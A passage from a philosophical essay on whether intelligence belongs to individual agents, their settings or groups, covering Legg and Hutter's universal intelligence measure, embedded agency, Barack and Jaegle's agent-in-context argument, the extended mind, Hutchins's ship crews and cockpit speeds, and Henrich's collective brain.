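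Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply, because they give simple environments more weight. An agent that looks for simple patterns can therefore do better than average on their measure, as the second searcher did when the boxes usually matched.

That reply is correct about the theorem, but unequal weights don't guarantee that agents will get different scores. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal reference machine on which every program begins with a string of random bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All the scrambling strings have equal weight, so over a fixed lifetime, no action is more likely than any other to bring a reward. Every policy then gets the same score, even though the measure still gives shorter programs more weight. The machine is contrived, and the result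 holds only for a lifetime fixed in advance. Still, it shows that Legg and Hutter need a suitable reference machine as well as a preference for simplicity.

Leike and Hutter also prove a result that doesn't depend on any weights. No agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, so this comparison can't be used to rank agents. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, there is a computable environment that gives full reward forever after one choice and nothing after the other, and a second that does the opposite. Each policy therefore does better than the other in some environment.

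This theorem supports the relativity claim more strongly than the example of A and B, which concerned one choice of weights in one formula. The theorem applies to anyone who wants to rank agents over all computable environments, because they must decide how many losses in some environments a win in another offsets, and an agent's behaviour can't settle that. It doesn't apply to a narrower set of environments in which one agent wins everywhere, but then the evaluator has specified a task set, as the relativity claim requires.

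### Goals and simplicity

Legg and Hutter made reward part of the environment so that an evaluator could give an agent any goal. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, objects that the tester's goal may not be the subject's. People who test animals choose the tasks and rewards, but the animal may fit the test into its own purposes. A novice in a navigation simulator might care less about the points than about not looking foolish in front of the instructor. Bruiger holds that intelligence always belongs to someone and is "measured by someone with a particular yardstick for particular purposes".

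One reply is that no tester picks the goals in Legg and Hutter's sum, because it includes every computable way of giving out rewards. But the reference machine still determines how much each goal counts. The sum also doesn't distinguish an agent that ignores the reward from one that seeks it and fails. This hardly matters for a machine built to collect reward, but a person's or a dog's low score could reflect a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability, and an evaluator would need other evidence to tell which.

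The preference for simplicity is a separate assumption. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome tying intelligence to success in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and expect people, and perhaps future machines, to interpret it differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple hypotheses or environments are more likely to be true than complex ones, since simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. Finally, they ask why a scientist should choose one hypothesis instead of reporting what follows from every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence.

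Surveys with missing answers illustrate the concern. Suppose 60 per cent of a sample answer a question and half of those say yes. If nobody knows anything about the other 40 per cent, the true share of yeses could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The simplest assumption is that the people who didn't answer are like the people who did, which gives 50 per cent. Asking more people won't test this assumption if the same kinds of people keep refusing to answer. The problem is common. Dominitz and Manski report that the response rate to the main US household employment survey was 67.1 per cent in July 2025, and that recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2 per cent of the people they contact.

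Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter. Kolmogorov complexity gives "simplicity" an exact meaning once somebody has chosen a reference machine, so the complaint about vagueness becomes the earlier problem of choosing that machine. And AIXI weighs all the hypotheses that fit its history instead of choosing one. But in the survey case, it would still need weights for hypotheses that no further answers could distinguish, and its estimate would depend on those weights however many answers it received.

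Legg and Hutter could also say that the weights only reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses and don't describe which environments are common. They then wouldn't have to show that the world is simple. But if simple hypotheses aren't more likely to be true, it is hard to see why an agent that prefers them is more intelligent and not just better suited to the test. Dominitz and Manski cite work by Tom Sterkenburg, who defends Occam's razor in machine learning as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple. That kind of defence supports using simple methods in a certain type of learning problem, but it doesn't establish one set of weights for every environment.

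Decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski prefer, doesn't supply the missing weights. A decision maker who follows it discards an action if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. There is usually no single best choice among the remaining actions. If the possible states are all the computable environments, Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that this step discards no policies. So the theorist must either accept that agents have no overall ranking or add a rule for choosing among them.

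### Agents inside their environments

In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent and the environment exchange messages, and nothing the environment does can change how the agent computes its next action. But a real computer can overheat or run out of memory, and somebody can rewrite its program. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) compare the standard model to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that outside forces could alter its memory. The model also ignores the time an agent needs to think, so a machine built to AIXI's definition would compute for ever and never act.

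Michael Timothy Bennett makes a related objection. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so a program's behavior depends on the machine that runs it. Bennett argues that crediting software alone with intelligence repeats the old division between mind and body, and he calls this computational dualism. This is a good objection to ranking programs by their text, but it is weaker against Legg and Hutter's formula, in which an agent is a rule leading from histories to actions. Two computers that run the same program but behave differently count as two agents under the formula.

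Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the environment in two steps. They first store its program and its memory in the environment, which can read and alter both, although a separate machine still runs the program. An environment of this kind can recognise one particular agent and give it nothing while giving full reward to all others, so no agent is at least as good as every other in all environments. In the second step, the environment also runs the program. The agent is then just a region of the world, like one tape of a many-tape computer, and the value of a history h of that region is

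V(h) = Σ ρ(p|h) [γ u(hp) + V(hp)]

Here p is a possible next content of the region, and ρ(p|h) is the probability that the world's dynamics produce it. The function u measures how good the history is once p has happened, and γ is the weight of that moment in the total. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among all programs up to some maximum length.

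Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it scores one point for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square develops ways to avoid them. Once the square starts interacting with the cells around it, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it began. Orseau and Ring say their framework lets people ask "Who is the agent?", but they don't answer the question.

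This model fits a real machine better, though researchers disagree about how useful it is. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined agents that can modify themselves and treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the world. According to *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one simple design for such agents allows them to put off an important task forever. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

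Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change AIXI as little as possible. They compare the original to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Their variant, joint AIXI, predicts its own actions along with everything else. They consider a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the variant's method of prediction never becomes reliably confident of this rule, which a person would see almost at once.

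The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because an adversary has to choose the actions and no computer program could generate the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. When they rescale the predicted probabilities to always add up to one, the method learns any environment that doesn't involve chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that they meant joint AIXI to illustrate the difficulties of embedding an agent, not to solve them. As a solution, Wyeth and Hutter favour an earlier design, reflective AIXI. It still assumes unlimited computing power, but it gives the agent and its possible environments access to the same idealised source of answers, so the agent can reason about a world containing agents like itself.

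The separation objection establishes a limited version of the relativity claim. A physical agent's performance depends on its computing time, its memory and what its surroundings can do to it, so a score that leaves out these factors describes an idealised agent. An evaluator could include some of them by scoring a machine's actual behaviour, including its delays, but the standard model can't represent an environment that rewrites the agent.

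The objection does not also support the bearer claim, even though an agent with no clear boundary is hard to credit with anything. Orseau and Ring write that genuine choice belongs only to whatever set up the agent's initial program, such as its programmers. But they add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. If credit passes to whatever produced the agent, it doesn't stop at the crew or the ship. Someone who thinks the crew is the bearer needs a reason to stop there other than the fact that every agent is part of the physical world.

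### Treating a total as an inner capacity

Bruiger also argues that researchers observe intelligent behaviour and then infer a property inside the agent that is supposed to cause it. He compares this to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works because it contains a "dormitive principle". Legg and Hutter's score can be misused in the same way. It is a weighted total of the rewards an agent would collect, so a high score can't explain why the agent collects a lot of reward.

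Leike and Hutter give another reason not to treat the score as a quantity inside the agent. In their version, later rewards count for less and less, so an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by copying a long enough list of AIXI's first actions and then repeating one action forever. The list might be extremely long, but the agent would only look up entries in it, and it could still score nearly the same as an agent that learns.

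Legg and Hutter can accept this, as they accepted Block's table of replies. A total can also be useful without being a cause. A ship's record of groundings doesn't explain why the ship runs aground, but an insurer can still use it to set a premium. The score would be useful in the same way if it predicted success in environments that the evaluator didn't sample. A high score from Legg and Veness's method is a good reason to expect success on further programs drawn at random from the same machine. To expect success elsewhere, an evaluator needs evidence that the new environments reward the same abilities. So this charge shows that the existence of a score doesn't prove an agent has general ability, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks it.

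### From individuals to crews

All of this applies to groups too. If A and B are the policies of two crews, changing the weights reverses the crews' ranking just as it reversed the agents'. For any two crews that act differently, each has some environment that favours it over the other. A crew is also part of the physical world, and its members can fall ill or lose their charts. Someone who attributes intelligence to the crew rather than the navigator must still specify the environments and weights before saying how much of it the crew has.

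The need for weights therefore establishes the relativity claim for any single score over all computable environments, but it does not support the bearer claim. Evidence for that claim would have to concern how the work gets done. For example, an investigator could remove the plotter's chart or replace the recorder and see whether what remained could still fix the ship's position.

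## Intelligence as a property of an agent together with its setting

Barack and Jaegle argue from cases in which removing part of a system leaves the rest unable to do the task. They conclude that no person or machine is intelligent alone, and that the bearer of intelligence is the agent-in-context, which can include tools, streets, language and other people as well as the agent. They present this as a claim about which systems have intelligence, not about how people use the word or how to test for it, so it is a version of the bearer claim.

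The argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks.
2. If a system has a disposition, there are some conditions under which it would show it.
3. A system can't be the thing that stops its own disposition from showing. If it seems to be, somebody has credited the disposition to the wrong system.
4. Agents without their settings generally fail to perform tasks, even when something prompts them to.
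5. So intelligence belongs to a larger system that includes parts of the setting.

### Intelligence as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if something struck it. Barack and Jaegle think intelligence is similar, because a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen.

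They consider two alternatives to treating intelligence as a disposition. If intelligence were a particular mechanism, then people with different brains would have different intelligences, and so would a person and a neural network that did equally well. If it were a capacity in a demanding sense, then someone who makes bad pancakes might not count as able to make pancakes at all. A disposition, by contrast, can be weak or strong. There is still a minimum, because a rock doesn't play tennis at all, even badly.

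Barack and Jaegle assume this definition and defend it only briefly, though it already favours their conclusion to some extent. If intelligence is success at tasks, then whatever that success depends on is relevant to intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence is what a person contributes to success, beyond the help available, could reject the argument at its first step.

### What a disposition implies

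Something is soluble if it would dissolve when put into water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first philosophers to study dispositions such as solubility recognised this close link with statements about what would happen, but their successors overlooked it for decades, until the study of possibility and necessity revived in the early 1970s. The simplest theory defines dispositions by this link: a thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus C if and only if it would give R if it underwent C.

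The philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this definition with an example that Lewis (1997) retells in *Finkish Dispositions*. A live wire is disposed to pass current to any conductor that touches it. Martin imagined a machine connected to such a wire that makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The untouched wire has the disposition, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call whatever interferes in this way a fink. Martin's machine can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live when a conductor touches it, in which case current would flow although the untouched wire lacks the disposition.

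Barack and Jaegle accept that the statement about what would happen doesn't define a disposition, but they argue that every disposition implies such a statement. They say we should evaluate that statement for things as they actually are. Ordinary glass doesn't harden on impact, so it would break if struck. A critic who imagines a glass made of "superunbreakabilium", which is fragile until something strikes it, has changed what the word "glass" refers to.

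That answers examples with imaginary materials, but finks don't have to be imaginary. Lewis points out that Martin's machine could be little more than a fast circuit breaker. A wire with one attached can be live even though current wouldn't flow long enough to kill someone who touched it. Barack and Jaegle reply that a fink always changes the system by adding or removing something. But the statement is still false of the wire, which is the thing with the disposition. Lewis regards such statements as rough generalisations that hold for most things. If he is right, a system's failure to respond is evidence that it lacks the disposition but doesn't prove it.

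Barack and Jaegle also weaken their premise to avoid another objection. They claim only that a disposition comes with some stimulus and response in every possible situation, not that the pair is always the same. They compare this to living in a city, where everyone must have some neighbour, but it doesn't have to be any particular person.

### The battery, the wire and the socket

To show how a whole can have a disposition that its parts lack, Barack and Jaegle describe a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. When connected properly, they will light a bulb screwed into the socket. The battery alone can produce a current but can't deliver it to a bulb. The wire can carry a current but can't produce one, and the socket can only pass on current that reaches it. No single part or pair of parts can light a bulb, but the whole system will unless somebody interferes, for example by short-circuiting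 it.

Barack and Jaegle call a system that is its own fink an autofink, and they argue that autofinks are impossible. Suppose a system is disposed to light bulbs, so that it would light one under the right conditions, but part of the system would prevent the bulb from lighting under the same conditions. Then the system would not light the bulb, which contradicts the supposition that it would. So if a system looks like an autofink, either it lacks the disposition or somebody has drawn its boundary in the wrong place. For example, if we said that a battery alone was disposed to light bulbs, it would look like an autofink, because it fails to light one even when nothing else interferes.

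Philosophers disagree about whether autofinks are possible. If a muscular man's nerves made his muscles go limp whenever he tried to lift something heavy, some philosophers would say that he is strong but can't show it, and others that he isn't strong. The disagreement matters less for Barack and Jaegle's main cases, because the agents in those cases fail for lack of outside support, not because of internal interference.

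### Three navigators

Barack and Jaegle apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is in Manhattan without a notebook and wants to get from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. He makes wrong turns and doubles back, but the streets form a regular grid and the East River limits how far he can stray, so even random turns will get him there eventually. Notto keeps directions in a notebook and reaches his destination efficiently. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and wants to get back to his car, but with no streets or notes he can only wander.

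Whether a man counts as navigating depends on how much success we require. Barack and Jaegle set the threshold so that Otto passes and Wotto doesn't. Without his notebook, Notto would do no better than Otto, so they count the notebook as part of what navigates. Otto has no notebook but still does better than Wotto, so they count the street grid as part of what navigates too. They conclude that the system with the disposition is Otto-in-Manhattan rather than Otto, and that every agent considered alone is an autofink in the same way.

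Comparisons like these show that success depends on the setting, but they can equally show that it depends on the person. Barack and Jaegle note that without his illness, Wotto could have learned to find his way by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. The woods would be the same, so the difference between getting back and staying lost would be due to him.

There is also a problem with how Barack and Jaegle apply the test. The battery system needs a bulb to produce light, yet they don't count the bulb as part of the system. Screwing it in is one of the conditions under which the system shows its disposition. We could treat Manhattan the same way and say that Otto would reach the museum if somebody put him there. They say exactly this when they first test Otto, and he passes. The test requires only some stimulus to which the system would respond, so being in Manhattan and wanting to reach the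 museum should be enough. Even Wotto would pass, because he would presumably do as well as Otto if somebody moved him to Manhattan. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether the street grid is part of the system that navigates or a condition under which Otto navigates.

### A glass and a hard floor

A glass usually breaks if it falls on stone and often survives if it falls on a thick carpet. We still attribute the fragility to the glass alone, although the floor helps to determine whether it breaks. Someone who holds the individual view can likewise attribute the intelligence to Otto alone, although the streets help to determine how well he does.

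Lewis offers a reason to attribute the disposition to the glass. He assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things that are exactly alike in themselves, and subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. In his example, a sorcerer resolves to protect one of many identical glasses by casting a hardening spell if anything ever strikes it. That glass would not break if struck, but Lewis counts it as just as fragile as the others because it is exactly like them. On this view, an exact copy of Otto in the woods would have all of Otto's dispositions but couldn't show them there.

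Philosophers disagree about whether all dispositions are intrinsic. Park reports that Mark Johnston and George Molnar also hold that they are, while Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic and gave six examples. In a standard case, a key loses its power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. Someone who thinks all dispositions are intrinsic can answer that the key keeps its power to open locks of a certain shape and that the door no longer has such a lock. Park argues against both McKitrick's definition and her examples.

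Barack and Jaegle could use extrinsic dispositions against Lewis. If intelligence is like the key's power to open the door, Wotto could become less intelligent by walking into the woods, without any change in his brain. But that power, though it depends on the lock, still belongs to the key rather than to a system made of the key and the lock. So if McKitrick is right, an agent's intelligence could depend on its setting and still belong to the agent.

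Lewis also describes dispositions that come in pairs. Suppose a disc would cause him to see yellow if he and the disc came together. He says we can attribute a disposition to the disc, to him, to each of them, or to the pair. In ordinary cases it doesn't matter which we choose. Likewise, Otto-in-Manhattan can be disposed to reach the museum while Otto is disposed to find museums in cities with regular streets. Barack and Jaegle need a stronger claim, because they hold that only agents-in-context are intelligent.

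### Which parts of the setting belong to the system

Barack and Jaegle raise a similar objection themselves and call the problem "profound". A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle use "grounds" for whatever enables a system to do something, whether it is inside the system or, like the carbon dioxide, outside it. The autofink test can show that a system is too small, and applying it repeatedly identifies everything necessary for the task. But Otto can't navigate without oxygen either, so the test alone would make the air part of the intelligent system.

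Barack and Jaegle therefore add a specificity condition. For a given agent and type of task, a part of the setting belongs to the system only if the task requires it and it is not also present across other types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and solve mathematics problems, so oxygen is not part of the system. They argue that the condition does not exclude the agent, which is also present in all its tasks, because asking which parts of the setting belong to the system already presupposes an agent.

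The condition excludes oxygen but gives odd results elsewhere. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but not to bend towards the light or draw water from the soil over the next few minutes. If we applied the condition to plants, carbon dioxide would be specific to one activity and so would count as part of the system, which is the opposite of the intended verdict. The condition would also seem to exclude language, because people use it in so many kinds of task, yet Barack and Jaegle name language as something an agent's context may include. Similarly, Notto's notebook would count if he used it only for directions, but might not if he used it for everything.

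Barack and Jaegle claim that the repeated autofink test is necessary for identifying the intelligent system, and that the two conditions together handle a range of central cases. They don't claim that the pair is necessary or sufficient, and they allow that other conditions may prove useful. They also accept that the boundary may be vague. Vagueness alone isn't a serious fault, since mountains don't have exact edges either. A more serious problem is that the condition seems to misclassify fairly clear cases, so it gives little support for including the street grid and excluding the air.

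In a footnote, they say they would be content to say instead that agents simply are what they call agents-in-context. That would make their view much less of a challenge to the individual view, because both sides could agree that agents are intelligent and disagree only about how far an agent extends.

### The extended mind

The three navigators come from a more famous argument about where the mind ends. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with research on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine a shape turned through 90 degrees, but only about 300 to turn it on the screen with a button, including 200 to select the button. They often turn it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that a process is part of thinking, wherever it happens, if it would count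 as part of thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the proposal from thinking to beliefs. Their Otto, like Barack and Jaegle's Notto, has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

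Not every source of information qualifies. Otto's notebook is a clear case because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he trusts them automatically, and they are there because he accepted them in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last of these features is essential. They also consider the objection that real thinking has to be portable. They answer that reliable access is what matters, and that an engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt has it. Another person could play the same role as the notebook, for instance one partner in an unusually interdependent couple.

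This conflicts with Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he uses it constantly and in all sorts of situations. Under the specificity condition, that would be a reason to leave it out. The condition favors including the Manhattan grid, which is specific to navigation, but Clark and Chalmers's criteria count against it, because Otto can't take the grid with him and never wrote or accepted any information in it.

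Clark and Chalmers also draw a different conclusion about the bearer. They say that Otto himself is a combination of organism and external resources, so the notebook becomes part of the agent, and the agent still has the beliefs. Like Hutchins, they are writing about cognition, which can go wrong. If the notebook contained the wrong address, Otto would still have an extended belief, but it would be false and would lead him to the wrong place.

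In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and have Clark answer that it was "coupled to the mathematician". They accuse him of confusing being causally connected to something with being part of it. The neurons that control a muscle interact with it closely, but they aren't part of the muscle. Likewise, Otto's close and reliable connection to his notebook doesn't make it part of his memory. They say that showing it is part of his memory requires a theory of what makes a process cognitive.

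Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, unlike the meaning of written words or stop signs. They add that the evidence suggests brains process information differently from phones, cameras and other devices. Piredda (2017), who defends the extended mind, says in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept thinking outside the head as a logical possibility.

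Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. A defender of his view doesn't have to say that a pencil thinks, since a neuron doesn't think either and is still part of a system that does. This answers the joke well, but it doesn't show that the pencil is part of a thinking system in the way the neuron is. Kirchhoff warns in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from similar function lead either to "cognitive bloat", in which too many things count as part of thinking, or to an impasse over how closely the functions have to match.

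Barack and Jaegle can avoid part of this objection. They define intelligence by success at tasks, so they don't have to show that anything in the notebook or the street grid resembles thinking. But they still have to infer that the street grid is part of what is intelligent from the fact that Otto depends on it, and the objection that being connected to a system doesn't make something part of it applies to that inference.

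### Context, tasks and comparison

One of three consequences Barack and Jaegle draw from their thesis is that intelligence is context-bound. They compare Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred spent years mastering his craft, but George makes far better tools with far less effort. George would beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but lose to him on a test of the skills Fred's world required. We might expect Fred to do better if both grew up in George's world. But Fred's success also depended on his family's access to apprenticeships and his willingness to obey a master for years, which might not help him there. The example is invented, so it can't show how much of Fred's ability would carry over, but it does show that his record in one world doesn't establish how he would do in another.

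This raises the worry that every small change in the setting creates a new bearer of intelligence, so that nobody could compare Notto in the morning with Notto in the evening. Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy to the line y = mx + b. Changing x moves to another point on the same line, while changing m or b gives a different line. Likewise, some changes in a setting leave the agent-in-context the same, and others produce a new one. But they don't say which changes are which, and they allow that a change in any detail might produce a new one. Anyone making a comparison therefore has to decide first which changes leave the agent-in-context the same.

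They also conclude that intelligence is task-specific. A mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one. They consider a benchmark that averages many tasks to be one more specific task, that of scoring well on the benchmark, and they say the same of universal intelligence. They do not object to comparing agents on such a test in a fixed setting, as long as nobody calls the result general intelligence.

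The remaining consequence is that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no measure of it applies independently of agent and context. When each of two agents does better on a different test, the one that scores higher overall depends on how the tests are weighted, as it does with Legg and Hutter's measure. Barack and Jaegle deny that there is a further fact about which is more intelligent. Yet they accept that a man is more intelligent with a notebook than without it, given a measure such as how often he reaches his goal in a certain period. They therefore allow comparisons once someone has chosen a measure, which is hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that comparing agents-in-contexts is "ill-posed".

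They infer that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. A machine that beat the smartest human at every current task would not change their minds, because the technology behind it would also have changed the human setting, which would now include the machine. Since this reply would apply to any machine, however capable, the impossibility follows from their definition of intelligence and implies no limit on what machines will do.

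### The bearer claim and the relativity claim

All three consequences are compatible with the individual view, because Otto's ability could differ between Manhattan and the woods and still be his in both places. Barack and Jaegle say that "A is intelligent" is short for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is a setting to which A has adapted. An opponent can agree that "A is intelligent" leaves out the setting but complete it as "A is intelligent in X", which attributes the intelligence to A alone rather than to A and X together.

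Their argument therefore supports the relativity claim but not the bearer claim. If intelligence is success at tasks, and success varies with the setting, then an amount of intelligence has meaning only relative to a setting. To establish the bearer claim, they would need a reason to treat the setting as part of the system rather than as a condition under which the agent acts. Their test doesn't provide that reason even for the battery, since it is true of the battery itself that it would light a bulb if connected to one through a wire and a socket.

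A better reason might come from what stays the same when circumstances change. Suppose Otto flew to Chicago, which also has a street grid, and found a museum in the same slow way. Otto-in-Manhattan would no longer exist, but Otto would have done the same thing in both cities, which suggests he brought some of the ability with him. The bearer claim would be stronger if nobody could carry the ability out of the arrangement, as may be true of a ship's crew near port.

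## Intelligence as a property of groups and cultures

Some people argue that groups have an intelligence of their own because no sailor can take the crew's way of fixing the ship's position with him when he leaves. They also point to how inventions build up over generations, to the many parts that make up a single person, and to human evolution. These arguments are separate, and some support only the causal claim.

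### How a bearing becomes a position

Hutchins describes a ship's crew in the terms cognitive scientists use for a single mind. He treats computation as creating, transforming and passing on representations, which can be numbers in a log as well as memories in somebody's head.

The crew's routine fits this description because a bearing changes form at each step. It begins as a reading on the alidade's scale, for example 136 degrees, and becomes spoken words and then an entry in the log. The plotter sets the hoey to 136, which turns the number into an angle between the tool's arm and its base. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins describes the last step, in which the plotter lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed landmark and the base lines up with the chart's directions. The plotter then draws a pencil line along the arm, and the ship must be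 somewhere on that line.

Hutchins wrote in 1990, in a passage that Blomberg quotes, that "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it." If the steps are so simple, much of the crew's success must come from how the steps fit together. This is why Hutchins says a group's cognitive properties depend on its organisation and differ from those of its members.

Hutchins explored the idea with a computer simulation in which several small neural networks stood for people interpreting ambiguous evidence. When the networks influenced one another strongly from the start, they tended to settle on the same interpretation and keep it despite contrary evidence. When they formed their own views first, the group considered more possibilities, so more communication isn't always better. The simulation also limits what Hutchins can claim. It derives the group's behaviour from the members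 and the connections between them, so the group's properties are unpredictable only to someone who knows the members but not the connections.

He found a better case when the ship lost steam power on its way into harbour and the gyrocompass, which had supplied true directions, failed. The sailors could now measure a landmark's direction only relative to the bow. To get the true bearing, someone had to add that angle to the magnetic compass heading and two corrections, one for the ship's own magnetism and one for the difference between magnetic north and true north. For example, if the compass shows 20 degrees, the corrections are 2 and 14 degrees, and the landmark lies 100 degrees clockwise from the bow, then the true bearing is 136 degrees.

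Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions. But the heading and the two corrections are the same for every landmark, so a crew that adds them once needs only five additions. The crew eventually divided the work this way. According to Hutchins, nobody had planned it. The men adjusted to the partial results they received from one another, and were already following the new arrangement before any of them recognised it.

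Hutchins makes a similar case about memory in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. As an airliner slows to land, the pilots must extend panels called slats and flaps, which reshape the wing so that it can still hold the plane up. The speeds at which they do this depend on the plane's weight. In the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, the pilots open a booklet to the card for their weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with nothing extended and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully out. The pilots then slide markers around the rim of each airspeed dial to match the card. On the way down, they can compare the needle with the markers instead of recalling the numbers. Hutchins calls the booklet a long-term memory of the cockpit. It works like the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's example, except that two people share it and use it to check each other's work.

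Hutchins's argument supports a version of the bearer claim for cognition but not yet for intelligence, since the cognition he attributes to groups includes confirmation bias as well as memory. Giere accepts that the crew is a cognitive system but, as Blomberg reports, holds that the knowledge of the ship's position is in the plotter's head. Critics also say that the members' actions and messages explain everything the crew does, so attributing intelligence to the crew itself would explain nothing more.

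That reply is less convincing for the new division of labour, since no member had it in mind when the crew began to follow it. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a system might count as an agent if it computes with representations that none of its members has. An investigator could explain the new arrangement by describing how each man responded to the numbers he received, but this wouldn't show that the crew as a whole lacks the ability. A circuit lights a bulb even though we can explain how it does so by describing what the battery, wire and socket each do.

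Someone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition can agree with all this and score the crew as one agent without accepting that intelligence belongs to the crew rather than to its members. Someone on the bridge has to choose landmarks whose lines will cross at steep angles when the ship reaches its next position, and that takes individual judgement.

### The collective brain

People depend on strangers who died long ago as well as on those they work with. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the computer scientist Alan Turing (1948) considered how a machine might become intelligent and compared its education with a person's. He wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. People have to spend about twenty years absorbing others' techniques, and may then make a few discoveries of their own. Turing concluded that we should regard the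 search for new techniques as "carried out by the human community as a whole".

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that innovations emerge when people who are good at learning from one another live in connected societies, which they call collective brains. They reject the common view that a talented few invent things and everyone else copies them. The rate of innovation depends heavily on how sociable people are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and practices vary.

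Henrich gives a numerical example in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In a population of Geniuses, each person has a one-in-ten chance of inventing a certain device. In a population of Butterflies, the chance is one in a thousand. But a Genius has only one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten, and anyone whose friend has the device learns to make it half the time. Let p be the chance of inventing the device alone, n the number of friends, and q the share of people who end up with it. The share settles where

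q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q/2)^n

The part after the first minus sign is the chance that a person neither invents the device nor learns it from any friend. The value of q is about 18 per cent for Geniuses and 99.9 per cent for Butterflies. On average, a Butterfly with the device passes it on to five others, so it spreads through the population, while a Genius passes it on to only half a person.

The result depends on how well people copy. If Butterflies learned from a friend with the device only one time in twenty, each would pass it on to half a person on average, as each Genius does, and only about 0.2 per cent of Butterflies would end up with it. The example assumes that a Genius is a hundred times more likely to invent the device than a Butterfly. The example therefore shows that we can't infer how inventive people are from the tools they have, but it doesn't show that inventiveness belongs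 to the population.

Most claims about collective brains are causal. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a collective brain can make each person in it more innovative, and that this helps explain why IQ scores have risen so much over time. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), a press release about their research, Muthukrishna grants that raw skills vary but says that being social helps an innovator more than being smart. He attributes the difference between Steve Jobs and an ordinary person to exposure to new and different ideas.

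The individualist can accept this, because a teacher causes a pupil's skill without being part of it. If a violin teacher dies, the pupil can still play. Turing's young man likewise learned his techniques from other people, but after twenty years he has them himself.

Russell and Muthukrishna come closer to claiming that intelligence belongs to the group when they write that innovations no more need a specific innovator than thoughts need a particular neuron. The history of science offers some support. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out the theory of natural selection, so it would probably have appeared even if one of them had died young. But this shows only that neither man was indispensable. Each still worked out the theory, just as each engine of a two-engine aircraft produces thrust even if the aircraft can fly on one.

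Institutions are a better basis for the bearer claim. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart* that cultural evolution produces political, legal and scientific institutions that can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". A jury that has to hear both sides before it votes may reach a better verdict than the same twelve people would without such rules. Unlike teaching, which is over by the time the pupil performs, a court's rules apply while the jury is deciding. If the jurors decide well only under those rules, that is some reason to attribute the ability to the jury as an organised body. Hutchins gives the same kind of reason for crews.

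### Individuals as collectives

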